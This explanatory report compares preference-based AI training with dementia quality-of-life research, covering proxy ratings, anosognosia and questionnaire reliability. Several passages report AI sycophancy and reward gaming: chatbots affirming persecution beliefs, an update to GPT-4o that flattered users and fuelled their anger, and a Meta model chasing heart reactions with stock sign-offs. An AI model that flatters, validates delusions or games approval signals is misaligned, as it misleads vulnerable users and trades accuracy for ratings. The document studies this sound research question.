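# Learning from Feedback When Raters' Judgment Is Impaired or Proxies Disagree

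## Preference training and quality-of-life ratings: the background

Developers train many AI models partly on people's ratings. A person rates a single answer or chooses between two, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones people preferred. This is called preference-based training. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but some newer methods don't use reinforcement learning. All of these methods rely on the assumption that a rating indicates something about what is good for the rater.

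That assumption is doubtful for people with dementia, which can damage memory, judgment and insight (awareness of one's own impairments). Since at least the 1990s, researchers have compared patients' ratings of their own lives with ratings by relatives and care staff. Nobody appears to have trained an AI model on ratings by people with dementia, so any conclusions about AI training drawn from this research are inferences.

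### Two raters who disagree

*Quality of Life Assessments in Individuals With Young-Onset Dementia and Their Caregivers* reports that people who developed dementia unusually young rated their own quality of life at 35.7 out of 52 on average, while carers rated the patients' quality of life at 29.0. For example, a man with dementia might mark most things in his life as good, for a total of 36, while his daughter fills in the same questionnaire about him and marks most things as fair, for a total of 29.

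Someone now has to decide which score to use, perhaps to judge whether a new care plan is working. His score may leave out troubles he has forgotten, and hers may reflect how tired she is. *Quality of life and factors affecting it in patients with Alzheimer's disease* describes one standard rule, which doubles the patient's score, adds the carer's and divides by three. This gives the man a combined score of 33.7, but the two-to-one weighting is the same however much insight the patient has lost.

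In the AI counterpart, a user might tell a chatbot that the neighbours are plotting against them and press thumbs-up when it emphatically agrees. A psychiatrist reading the exchange would call the answer harmful. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found some similar exchanges, in which the model validated stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". Fewer than one in a thousand conversations posed a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality.

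The same researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The thumbs-up rate was above average for conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions, and for those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when users had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret, so people marked down the harm they noticed. This evidence is limited because an AI classifier, not a clinician, flagged the conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

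In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between conflicting judgments of an update to its GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), users in a small trial liked the update, while some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and launched it. The update flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days and later called the launch the wrong decision. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training signal, which OpenAI thought had probably contributed to the problem.

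### How ratings train a model

Preference-based training starts from a model that can already write. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the rest into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimising the AI model against that reward model.

The feedback usually consists of comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that officeholders change, and the rater preferred that answer. Choosing between two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. Companies can also collect reactions from their products, where a user rates a single answer without comparing it to another.

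The reward model is a second model, which assigns each answer a score, r, for how much people will prefer it. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so raters should choose A about 73 times in 100. Developers fit the scores by adjusting them until the choices raters actually made are as probable as possible.

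Adding ten to both scores would leave the 0.73 unchanged. Comparisons can therefore determine only the differences between scores, so a high score does not show that an answer is good. If both answers in a pair would hurt the reader, the reward model still learns to score one higher. When users react to single answers, developers can instead fit a model that predicts the chance of a positive reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of this kind that was fitted at Meta to the heart reactions users attach to about 0.1% of its chatbot's messages.

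In the last step the AI model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process can drive the AI model towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore maximise the average reward minus a penalty:

average reward − τ × KL(new model ‖ original model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the original's, and τ sets how strongly training penalises that movement. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the AI model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. Developers now also train on material that AI models generate from written principles, but human feedback remains central, according to Sharma and colleagues.

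### How a life gets a score

The World Health Organization defines quality of life (QoL) as people's "perceptions of their position in life", relative to their own goals and concerns. Under this definition, self-report, a person's own rating, is the natural measure. A proxy, someone who rates on the person's behalf, provides a different measure that depends on the instructions. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers can ask a proxy how the patient would answer (the proxy-patient perspective) or for the proxy's own view of the patient's situation (the proxy-proxy perspective). For example, a daughter may think her father would rate his QoL as good while she would rate it as fair, and both would be honest answers to the same item.

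The QOL-AD, one of three questionnaires that recur in this research, was designed for Alzheimer's disease. Respondents rate 13 items, including physical health, mood, memory, marriage, money and life as a whole, from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), so totals run from 13 to 52. In the family version, a family member rates the patient's quality of life from their own point of view, not as they think the patient would rate it (the proxy-proxy perspective).

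In the DEMQOL, also made for dementia, an interviewer asks the patient 28 questions. The proxy version has 31, and carers give the answer they think the patient would have given, as *Proxy reporting of health-related quality of life for people with dementia* explains. The DEMQOL manual reserves the self-report version for people with mild or moderate dementia, according to *Factors associated with change over time in quality of life*, so people with severe dementia have only a proxy score.

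The EQ-5D is a general health measure with proxy versions for both perspectives. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Researchers turn the answers into a single index, with 1 as the best score, using the general public's valuations of different health states, as in the care-home study *Exploring self-report and proxy-report quality-of-life measures* (2020). Even an index based on a patient's own answers therefore partly reflects the public's views about how bad each problem is.

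Most studies describe patients' impairment using the MMSE, a 30-point test of cognition that does not measure insight. Lower scores mean greater impairment, and Engel and colleagues count 21 to 26 as mild, 10 to 20 as moderate and under 10 as severe.

One measure of disagreement between raters is the standardized mean difference (SMD), the gap between two average ratings in units of their standard deviation. It allows comparison across questionnaires with different scales. In the young-onset study, the gap was 6.7 points and the standard deviations were 6.9 and 6.4, so the SMD is about 1. That is large compared with the results of Engel and colleagues, who pooled many studies and found an SMD of about 0.5 when proxies gave their own view and 0.25 when they answered as the patient would.

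However, the standardized mean difference (SMD) can be small even when individual pairs disagree widely. If half the daughters rated their fathers' quality of life ten points higher than the fathers did, and half rated it ten points lower, the averages would match and the SMD would be zero. The intraclass correlation (ICC) reflects this disagreement because it measures agreement pair by pair. An ICC of 1 is perfect agreement, and anything below 0.5 is usually considered poor.

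### Errors that average out and errors that stay

Suppose that carers' ratings on the QOL-AD scatter randomly around the right score, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The average over 100 families will typically miss by only 0.6 points, because errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. Proxy bias doesn't cancel this way, because it shifts ratings in the same direction. If exhaustion also pulls every carer's rating down by 5 points, the average over 100 families will be about 5 points too low, and so will the average over 10,000.

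*Quality of Life Assessment in Older Adults with Dementia* (2021), a review of 19 studies, lists caregiver burden among the common influences on proxy ratings and depression among those on self-ratings. These influences do not always make a rating wrong. A carer's exhaustion mostly reflects the carer's own state, but a depressed patient who gives a low rating may be accurately reporting that life has got worse.

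The difference between random and systematic error also matters for reward models. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which concerns biases caused by raters' state while they work, argues that neural networks often tolerate a good deal of random error in their training labels but learn errors that run in one direction. It gives the example of a shift from choosing an answer 50% of the time to 53%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that shift corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.12.

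Optimisation can make this tilt much bigger. In the exact solution to the penalised objective, which Liu and colleagues give, a reward difference d multiplies the original model's odds between two answers by e^(d/τ). If the original model was equally likely to write either answer, the trained model favours the tilted answer by 1.13 to 1 when τ is 1, which matches the raters' own odds, and by about 11 to 1 when τ is 0.05. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies the same process, in which biased comparisons produce a biased reward and optimising that reward amplifies flattery.

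Experiments with artificially corrupted ratings seem at first to conflict. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), models that predict human scores on a ten-point scale handled random noise tolerably but did worse when simulated raters consistently scored too high or too low, or avoided the ends of the scale. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. A reward model's accuracy was 0.843 with clean labels, between 0.808 and 0.846 when the graded preference labels were systematically shifted, and 0.757 when half the labels were made random.

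The most likely explanation is that the two experiments measured different things. The first measured how closely predicted scores matched real ones, and a uniform shift in scores makes that match worse. The second measured whether the reward model picked the better of two answers, and a uniform shift can leave their order unchanged. If so, raters who are generous to every answer do little harm in preference-based training, and the more serious bias is favouring a particular kind of answer, such as agreeable ones.

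### Fact, feeling and choice

Whether a rating is mistaken depends on what it expresses. When the man with dementia marks his memory as good, he is making a factual claim, which a test can contradict. When he marks his mood as good, he is reporting a feeling, which his daughter can only infer. If he says he wants to go on living at home, he is making a choice, which may be unwise but cannot be inaccurate. The QOL-AD combines memory and mood into one total, with equal weight.

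A thumbs-up can reflect both how accurate an answer is and how satisfying the user found it, and experiments show that the two can diverge. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one AI model different instructions and tested how well it kept to the truth when a simulated user pushed back. The version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement scored 81.9%, compared with 59.6% for a version with no special instructions and 8.7% for one told to agree with the user. In studies where about 400 people discussed policy questions or got feedback on emails, participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. These results show that satisfaction is a poor guide to which model will keep to a true answer under pushback. They don't show that people reject true answers, because accuracy was tested in separate conversations.

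People's choice of AI system can also depend on how it makes them feel. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one to continue with. These people were more likely than the others to say that their pick understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

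Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, draws a related distinction between three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, provide evidence about matters of fact, or have the authority to decide how the system should behave. Coyne has no separate category for feelings, but a report of a feeling can be evidence of how someone is doing.

Coyne points out that agreement between raters is a sensible check when they are judging the same fact, but not when they are exercising authority. By the same reasoning, a low ICC between father and daughter suggests that someone is wrong about his memory, but it is not a reason to discount his wish to stay at home.

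### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The dementia clinic and AI training line up roughly as follows.

| In dementia research | In preference-based training | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Patient rating their own life | User rating an answer they received | The patient judges a whole life, the user an answer or a conversation |
| Relative acting as proxy | Person or AI model rating on the user's behalf | A relative may have known the patient for decades |
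| Care staff acting as proxies | Paid annotators or clinicians rating answers | Staff see the resident daily; annotators may never meet the user |
| Questionnaire | Comparison screen or thumbs button, with the reward model that turns marks into scores | A questionnaire only records; a reward model also steers what users see next |

The QOL-AD questionnaire's items stay the same whatever marks a respondent gives, but a model in preference training changes in whatever direction raises its ratings. Casper and colleagues note that because the reward model learns from approval rather than from what is actually desirable, an AI model can exploit the gap between the two. This can include learning to manipulate some users.

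The Meta experiment shows the effect in a mild form. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight given to predicted heart reactions, and tested them on real users. Compared with the version that gave them no weight, the version with a small weight received 9.7% more hearts and the one with a larger weight 28% more. Helpfulness scores dropped further as the weight grew, and safety scores fell in both weighted versions. Training pushed too far produced a model that kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because users often leave a heart when closing a warm conversation. This happened even though the training included a penalty throughout for drifting from the original model.

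## How loss of insight changes what people report

Raters can only report problems they know about, and dementia can leave people unaware of their own. The neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word anosognosia in 1914 for people who did not realise that a stroke had paralysed them (Hallam, Chan and colleagues, *What are the neural correlates of meta-cognition and anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease*, 2020). Doctors now use the term for unawareness of many conditions, including the memory loss of dementia. Anosognosia differs in principle from denial, in which a person avoids an unwelcome truth for psychological reasons, but observers find the two hard to tell apart.

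The "petrified self" is one theory of how anosognosia arises in Alzheimer's disease. Normally, someone who keeps forgetting appointments notices and revises their opinion of their memory. Cacciamani, Houot and colleagues (2021), in *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease*, describe evidence that people with Alzheimer's may recognise a poor performance just after it happens but fail to store the lesson, and so go on describing themselves as they were before the illness. If this is right, the man with dementia who marks his memory as good is describing the memory he used to have.

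Estimates of how many people with Alzheimer's disease have anosognosia range from about 20% to 80%. That range is too wide to be much use unless readers know how researchers made the estimates.

### Three ways to measure insight

The simplest way to measure insight is a clinician's rating. For the Clinical Insight Rating Scale, the clinician interviews the patient and the carer separately, then scores the patient's insight into four things: the reason for the visit, their cognitive problems, their difficulties with everyday tasks, and whether the condition is getting worse. Each is scored 0 for full insight, 1 for partial or 2 for none, so totals run from 0 to 8.

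A second method compares the patient's answers with the carer's. The Anosognosia Questionnaire for Dementia (AQ-D) has 30 questions about the patient's cognitive difficulties, everyday tasks and changes in mood and interests. The patient and the carer both answer them. *Anosognosia in Dementia* lists the possible answers as never (0 points), sometimes (1), usually (2) and always (3), so each person's total can range from 0 to 90. The researcher then subtracts the patient's total from the carer's.

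If the father answers "sometimes" to a question about a memory problem and his daughter answers "always", that item adds 2 points to his AQ-D score. If his total is 20 and hers is 45, his score is the difference, 25. A score of zero would mean their totals matched, and a negative score would mean he reported more problems than she did.

The third method leaves the carer out. The patient takes a test and estimates how well they did, and the researcher compares the estimate with the result. One formula that Cacciamani and colleagues describe is:

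(estimated score − actual score) / maximum score × 100

If the father thinks he remembered 9 words from a list of 15 but actually remembered 3, he scores 40. An accurate estimate would score zero. This method is more objective, but it covers only the abilities that are tested, and even healthy people can find it hard to judge how they did on an unfamiliar task. The arithmetic also creates a problem, because someone who always guesses "about average" will seem more unaware the worse they perform, even though their way of guessing hasn't changed.

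Tondelli, Barbarulo and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Correlates of Anosognosia in Alzheimer's Disease and Mild Cognitive Impairment*, used all three methods on the same 27 patients. AQ-D scores correlated at 0.61 with clinicians' ratings and at 0.59 with patients' misjudgment of their performance on one test of planning and self-control, but only at 0.20 to 0.42 with their misjudgment on four other tests. The sample was small, but Tondelli and colleagues discuss an earlier study of 92 people with Alzheimer's, which also found that clinicians' ratings correlated with the patient–carer gap and not with errors in estimating test performance. This may be partly because the clinician has usually talked to the carer too.

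The methods also measure different kinds of awareness. Woods, Nelis and colleagues (2014), in *What contributes to a good quality of life in early dementia*, distinguish four levels: registering one's surroundings, monitoring how a particular task is going, judging one's abilities in general, and reflecting on the illness and what it means. The father might realise he has just done badly on a word list and still say that his memory is fine.

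This explains much of the range of 20% to 80%. Gallingani, Tondelli and colleagues (2025), in *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias*, attribute the range to differences in method and in how ill the patients were, and note that the figure rises when researchers count milder unawareness. Cacciamani and colleagues give a higher range, 40% to 91%. The studies at the low end all used the AQ-D, while one that used an interview that also covered social and emotional life found a higher figure.

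The cut-off also affects how many people are counted as lacking insight. Tondelli and colleagues counted anyone with 2 or more points out of 8 on the clinician's scale as anosognosic, so partial insight into two of the four subjects was enough. In *Does awareness of condition help people with mild-to-moderate dementia to live well*, Alexander, Martyr and colleagues (2021) used a much stricter cut-off. They asked 917 people about nine difficulties or changes typical of dementia and put only those who acknowledged none of them in the low-awareness group. That group had 83 people, or 9%. The sample included several types of dementia, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the others, but it shows that few people deny every difficulty.

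### When the carer is wrong

The AQ-D score of 25 measures the father's unawareness only if his daughter is right. *Altered Interplay Among Large-Scale Brain Functional Networks Modulates Multi-Domain Anosognosia* used a similar questionnaire and explicitly took the carer's answers as the "standard-of-truth" about the patient's abilities.

A little algebra shows the difficulty. Let T be the score that would describe the father's problems correctly. He understates them by u, his unawareness, and his daughter overstates them by b, her bias:

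- patient's total = T − u
- carer's total = T + b
- AQ-D score = (T + b) − (T − u) = u + b

The true score T cancels out, leaving only the sum of u and b. If the correct total is 45, the daughter is right and the father's unawareness accounts for all 25 points. If it is 33, he has understated his problems by 13 and she has overstated them by 12. If it is 20, he has perfect insight and the whole "anosognosia" score is her bias. The questionnaires would be the same in all three cases. A larger study would not help if most carers shared the bias.

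There are reasons to think that carers' bias, b, is not zero. In *The Longitudinal Association Between a Discrepancy Measure of Anosognosia*, Perales, Turró-Garriga and colleagues (2016) suggest that burdened or depressed carers may rate patients more pessimistically. *Assessment of apathy in neurological patients using the Apathy Motivation Index* found that the gap between patients' and carers' ratings of apathy was moderately related to the carer's burden and only weakly to the patient's cognitive ability. The link with burden does not prove that tired carers exaggerate, since a patient who can't see their own problems may be more tiring to look after.

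The same ambiguity affects studies that follow patients over time. In some that Cacciamani and colleagues review, the gap widened because relatives reported more and more problems while patients' own reports stayed the same. The petrified-self theory would predict this pattern, but it would also appear, to some extent, if carers were becoming exhausted.

Carers' reports can still be useful. Cacciamani and colleagues cite a study in which informants' ratings predicted patients' actual cognitive decline, even when the informant was not a spouse or did not live with the patient. The problem arises when disagreement is treated as proof of who is mistaken. By inference, an AI developer who judged users' reliability by how often they disagreed with an expert or an AI judge would make the same assumption, and any bias in the expert or AI judge would count against the users.

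### Insight, mood and quality of life

People with dementia who don't know what they have lost might rate their QoL too highly. Cacciamani and colleagues call the evidence that people with anosognosia report better QoL "compelling", and add that depression, not awareness, is the key driver. But the two papers they cite for these claims are about memory complaints and the effects of certain medicines, not this question, so studies that tested it are better evidence.

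Woods and colleagues ran one of the most thorough studies. They recruited 101 people with early-stage dementia from memory clinics in North Wales, along with a carer for each. Everyone with dementia scored at least 18 on the MMSE, with an average of 24.2, and none had major depression. They rated their own quality of life on the QOL-AD. The researchers measured awareness in five ways: the gaps between patients' and carers' ratings of the patient's memory, everyday activities and social behaviour; patients' estimates of their performance on a memory test; and a rating based on long interviews with both people.

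The researchers were concerned that a strong link between poor awareness and high QoL would cast doubt on self-report, but they did not find one. Lower awareness of memory problems correlated with higher self-rated QoL at 0.21, and lower awareness of difficulties with everyday activities at 0.22. The other three correlations were smaller and not statistically significant. Awareness of memory problems could account for only about 4% of the variation in QoL scores, compared with about 37% for depression, which correlated with QoL at −0.61. The MMSE had essentially no relationship with QoL (0.02).

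Most of the links appear to have been weak. Two of the five measures were significant, but that deserves little weight, because a correlation in a sample of about 100 has to reach roughly 0.2 to be significant and these two barely did. The test-performance measure, which does not depend on the carer, had a correlation of 0.16.

Woods and colleagues then tested whether mood explained even this. When they predicted QoL from unawareness of memory problems, the standardised coefficient was 0.263, meaning that people one standard deviation less aware rated their QoL about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. When they added depression to the model, the coefficient fell to −0.074, indistinguishable from zero. So among equally depressed people, awareness of memory problems made no detectable difference to their QoL ratings. *Examining the Pathways Between Self-Awareness and Well-Being* (2015)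 similarly found that, in 104 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's but not clinical depression, awareness was related to QoL only indirectly, through depressed mood.

The coefficient also vanished when Woods and colleagues added self-concept (how positively people view themselves) instead of depression. This suggests that some people may tend to give favourable answers about themselves. They would rate both their memory and their life highly, and the high memory rating would widen the gap with their carer's rating. Researchers would then see a link between "unawareness" and QoL that had little to do with brain disease.

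There is also more than one way to explain the link with mood:

- Losing insight may spare people distress.
- Depressed people may judge themselves harshly and so appear more aware than others.
- People who can't recognise their problems may also fail to recognise, or report, that they are sad. Adjusting for self-reported depression would then hide part of the effect of lost insight.

Studies like these measure everything at one time, so they cannot separate these explanations. *Awareness of memory functioning and quality of life for people with dementia*, a thesis that pooled 31 studies, found only a small association between awareness and depression, with results that varied widely.

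Alexander and colleagues provide the main evidence on the other side. In their much larger sample, the 83 people who acknowledged no difficulties averaged 41.0 on the QOL-AD, compared with 36.5 for everyone else, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Only 8% of the 83 had depressed mood, against 31% of the rest, but the difference in quality of life remained after the researchers adjusted for depressed mood.

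Several things could explain why the two studies' results differ. Alexander and colleagues compared an extreme group with everybody else, whereas Woods and colleagues looked at variation across the whole range. Alexander and colleagues also measured awareness of having dementia at all, which may matter more to people than awareness of particular failings. They adjusted for depression only as present or absent, but two people on the same side of the cut-off can have quite different moods, so some of the effect of mood probably remained in the results.

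The stage of the illness may also matter. Woods and colleagues describe an earlier study of 174 people in which those with impaired insight gave higher QoL ratings, but the difference was significant only in moderate dementia. In Nogueira, Belfort and colleagues' *Awareness of disease and Quality of Life of People with Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), a study of 179 Brazilians, the 59 people with the least awareness reported the highest QoL even though they had the most severe depression. This seems to conflict with the idea that unaware people rate their lives highly because they are less depressed. But patients and carers both filled in questionnaires, so the depression scores may partly reflect the carers' views.

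The evidence supports trusting self-rated QoL more in early dementia than later on. Loss of insight probably raises ratings somewhat, particularly when it is severe. In milder cases, mood seems to account for much of the effect.

### Why a high rating may not be a mistake

There are at least four reasons why the father might rate his life more highly than his daughter does, and only two of them involve an error.

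People who are unaware of a deficit may rate their memory as good because they don't remember forgetting things, and they are then wrong about a fact. They might also rate their finances as good without realising that they have stopped paying the bills. Their rating of life as a whole may depend partly on false beliefs and still be an honest account of how life seems to them. A memory test can't settle whether a contented life is worse for resting on a mistake, because that is a question about values.

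A man with dementia may be less depressed than his daughter assumes, in which case his report of his mood needs no correction. This holds even if he is cheerful only because he has lost insight, since the cheerfulness is real. Researchers have suggested that impaired insight may protect people with dementia from depression in this way.

A man with dementia who rates his quality of life highly may have adapted. He might once have cared about running his business and now care about lunch with his grandchildren, and by that standard his life is going well. The World Health Organization's definition of quality of life refers to people's own goals, so it would be odd to lower his score because his goals changed. *Happiness, positive emotions, and subjective well-being in dementia* describes a large British research programme that includes adaptation in its definition of living well with the condition.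 Adaptation complicates comparisons over time, because a person can give the same score while judging by a different standard.

Or he may have misunderstood the question, for example by rating how life used to be. This is a different kind of error, because his mark doesn't express his opinion at all. A misunderstanding could as easily make his score too low.

Answers to individual questions can help distinguish adaptation from unawareness. Someone who has adapted can rate their memory as poor and their life as a whole as good. Many people seem to manage something like this. In the study by Alexander and colleagues, 103 people could name their diagnosis, attribute it to illness or changes in the brain, and say that it would get worse. Most of them were not depressed, and they averaged 35.3 on the QOL-AD, a little below "good" per item. Some cases are intermediate. Alexander and colleagues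 describe a "self-maintaining" way of coping, in which people treat their difficulties as normal and carry on, and they acknowledge that such people might be both reluctant to admit symptoms and eager to present their lives as unchanged.

The same distinctions probably apply to ratings of AI answers, although this is an inference from clinical evidence. A user with dementia might press thumbs-up because they missed a false statement, because they were in a good mood, because they wanted company more than information, or because they misunderstood the button. Only the missed falsehood and the misunderstood button are mistakes. A developer who discounted all of this user's ratings would also discard accurate reports of what they enjoyed and wanted.

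### Insight into one thing but not another

People rarely lose insight into everything at once. *Awareness of disease in dementia* compared patients' and carers' answers on several subjects and found that they disagreed most about cognitive problems and everyday activities, and less about social, family and emotional matters. Among people with more advanced dementia whom the researchers classed as lacking awareness, patients and carers disagreed on about half the questions about deficits and everyday activities, but on only 22% of those about emotional matters. Using these figures to measure unawareness has the weakness already described, because they only show disagreement. Still, the pattern is plausible, since people have to remember their forgetting in order to report it, but not how they feel now.

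A person who misjudges their own memory can still report accurately that they are sad. Woods and colleagues found some support for this. Patients rated their QoL lower when their carers reported more severe irritability, so the patients' scores reflected something another person could observe, and not just a habit of giving cheerful answers. Nogueira and colleagues found a comparable link between psychiatric symptoms and self-rated QoL in people with preserved or mildly impaired awareness, but not in those whose awareness was severely impaired or absent.

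Reports of feelings can also be wrong. Gallingani and colleagues list a study of 47 people with Alzheimer's in which greater anosognosia was associated with more depression as reported by informants, but not as reported by the patients. Some patients may not have recognised their own low mood, or their relatives may have mistaken a lack of interest for sadness.

Insight can improve as well as decline over time. Alexander, Martyr and Clare report in *Changes in awareness of condition in people with mild‐to‐moderate dementia* that some people gain awareness several years after diagnosis. A single assessment is therefore a poor basis for deciding how far to trust someone's later ratings.

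If the same pattern holds for people's ratings of AI answers, the errors would be concentrated in certain topics. A user who wrongly believes their memory is fine might rate jokes and stories reliably, yet consistently prefer an answer telling them they don't need a pill reminder to one recommending it. Preference-based training is vulnerable to this bias, and a measure of the user's average reliability could easily miss it because most of their ratings would be sound.

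## What people with dementia can still report reliably

Researchers have four main ways to test whether someone with dementia can answer questions about their own life. The simplest is to see whether the person can complete the questionnaire. Researchers can have people talk through their answers, which shows whether they understood the questions. They can ask the same questions a week or two later to see whether the answers change. They can also check whether ratings are lower among people with an obvious reason to be unhappy, such as pain.

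An answer can pass some of these tests and fail others. The father who has lost insight and rates the memory he used to have will still be wrong about his memory, even if he finishes the questionnaire, understands every word and gives the same rating the next month. If he rates his mood as good in March and fair in April, his answer fails the retest, but possibly only because he has become sadder.

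People in the earlier stages of dementia can usually complete standard questionnaires. *How do quantitative studies involving people with dementia report experiences* (Gridley, Baxter and Birks, 2024) reviewed 22 British studies that used them. In one trial, 472 of 474 people with mild to moderate dementia answered the DEMQOL at the start. Response rates varied much more across the whole review, apparently with dementia severity and where people lived. Few studies explained why answers were missing.

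### Ratings that track real conditions

Self-report is harder in care homes. Beer, Flicker and colleagues (2010), in *Factors Associated with Self and Informant Ratings of the Quality of Life*, studied 351 people with dementia in care homes in Perth, Australia, whose median MMSE score was 14. Of these, 226 (64%) could rate their own QoL on a 15-item version of the QOL-AD. Their median MMSE score was 17, and their average rating was 41.5 out of 60.

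Residents under physical restraint, which included fixed tray tables and zipped bedding, rated their lives about 4 points lower than other residents did. Those who had fallen in the past month gave ratings 2.3 points lower, and those who reported pain gave ratings 3.5 points lower. The largest gap, for residents in whom researchers observed signs of pain, was 4.9 points, which is substantial given that the ratings had a standard deviation of 5.9.

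The results for restraint and observed pain are the most informative because they don't depend on what the resident said. Someone who complains about everything might report both pain and a poor life, so the two answers would be linked even if neither was accurate. That can't explain a link between a resident's rating and the use of a restraint such as a tray table. Beer and colleagues couldn't tell whether restraint made people unhappy or whether staff restrained people who were already distressed, but in both cases the ratings would reflect how residents actually felt.

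These differences are evidence about the group, not about each resident, because they could have appeared even if a quarter of the residents had answered at random. When Beer and colleagues put all the factors into one model, only restraint, reported pain and psychiatric symptoms were independently linked to self-rated QoL, and together they explained about 13% of the variation. The rest could come from other things that matter in people's lives, or from error. A retest would have helped to separate the two, but the researchers did not do one.

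The study also leaves out the 125 residents who could not rate themselves. Their median MMSE score was 5, so the average of 41.5 describes the less impaired two-thirds of the sample. If the excluded residents had averaged 30, the average for all 351 would be about 37, but nobody can know how they would have rated themselves.

### Where answers go wrong

Researchers can study how people arrive at their answers by asking them to think aloud. Kinchin, Conlon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-reporting quality of life in mild-to-moderate Alzheimer's disease* with 23 people living at home in Ireland. Eleven had Alzheimer's disease and twelve had Lewy body dementia, which may begin with problems in attention and planning and makes people's abilities fluctuate. Each person said what they were thinking as they worked through four questionnaires, and the researchers sorted the errors by the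 stage of answering at which they arose.

| Stage | Errors | Example of what goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the question | 42 | Not knowing what "dignity" means |
| Forming a judgment | 20 | Giving an explanation that contradicts the chosen answer |
| Choosing a response | 16 | Being unsure which option fits |
| Recalling information | 4 | Using the wrong period of time |

Kinchin and colleagues conclude that memory is not the main barrier. That conclusion may be too strong, because their method probably misses many memory failures. An interviewer can hear someone misunderstand a word, but will usually not know that the person has forgotten a bad week.

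The evidence that wording matters is stronger. People with dementia made errors on 8.4% of QOL-AD questions and 5.1% of questions in a general health questionnaire, but on 13.7% and 18.3% of questions in two questionnaires that asked what they were able to do or be rather than what they did. In one of these two, one item about "doing things that make you feel valued" produced 13 of the 21 errors. In earlier studies, people without dementia also made errors on about 4% to 6% of such questions.

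People spent about 83 and 68 seconds per question on the two harder questionnaires, compared with 42 on the QOL-AD and 57 on the general one. The harder questionnaires still took less time in total because they had fewer questions. Kinchin and colleagues interpret the shorter total time as a sign that people answered without fully engaging, but it seems more likely that they were working hard on questions they found confusing.

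Some errors would not show on the completed form. One participant said they didn't do a lot of things, then rated their ability to do things for fun as "excellent". Without the recording, a researcher might have attributed this to lost insight, when the participant may have misread the question. The interviewer also noticed that people often chose whichever option they had heard last.

Relatives or other care partners were present at 14 of the 23 interviews, and some influenced the answers. One participant wavered between several answer options for independence, then accepted the one the care partner suggested. A score like that is partly a proxy rating, even though the form records it as self-report.

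*Exploring older people's understanding of the QOL-ACC* (Lay, Crocker and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar study of 44 residents of Australian care homes. The QOL-ACC is a six-question survey that Australia uses to monitor care home quality. Residents with cognitive impairment had 32 problems answering the questions, compared with 18 in a similarly sized group without impairment.

Many of the problems came from the questions. When asked how often they could get around, some people in both groups reported how often they used a walking frame. A resident with no cognitive impairment and no pain couldn't work out how to rate the management of pain, and wanted to write "N/A". Only residents with impairment needed the interviewer to redirect them, for example because they had forgotten about the survey. This happened eight times, six of them on the first two questions and none on the last two,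 so some people may have needed more practice.

These studies suggest several ways to make questions easier:

- **Concrete wording.** People made fewer errors on questions about their present lives than on questions about abstract ideas such as dignity.
- **Answers that run in one direction.** Gridley and colleagues describe a study in which people with greater impairment had more trouble with a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" than with one from "not at all" to "a great deal".
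- **Less to remember.** Trigg, Jones and Skevington, in *Can people with mild to moderate dementia provide reliable answers*, put each question on a large-print card beneath a card showing the possible answers, and the interviewer read it aloud.

Offering help only when people ask for it may not be enough, because people who don't realise they have misunderstood a question have no reason to ask about it. In the study by Kinchin and colleagues, the questionnaire with the highest error rate was also the one on which people received the least help.

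### Asking the same question twice

Trigg and colleagues used their cards to develop a questionnaire, the Bath Assessment of Subjective Quality of Life in Dementia (BASQID). They tried 44 questions on 60 people from a memory clinic with MMSE scores of at least 12, and all but one person could complete them. Two weeks later, 29 of them answered again. The researchers measured consistency with kappa, which is 0 when answers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was above 0.4, which counts as at least moderate agreement, for 43 of the 44 questions.

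The total score on the 24 questions that the researchers kept had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.82 between the two occasions. This may be slightly too high, because they chose the questions partly for how consistently the same people answered them.

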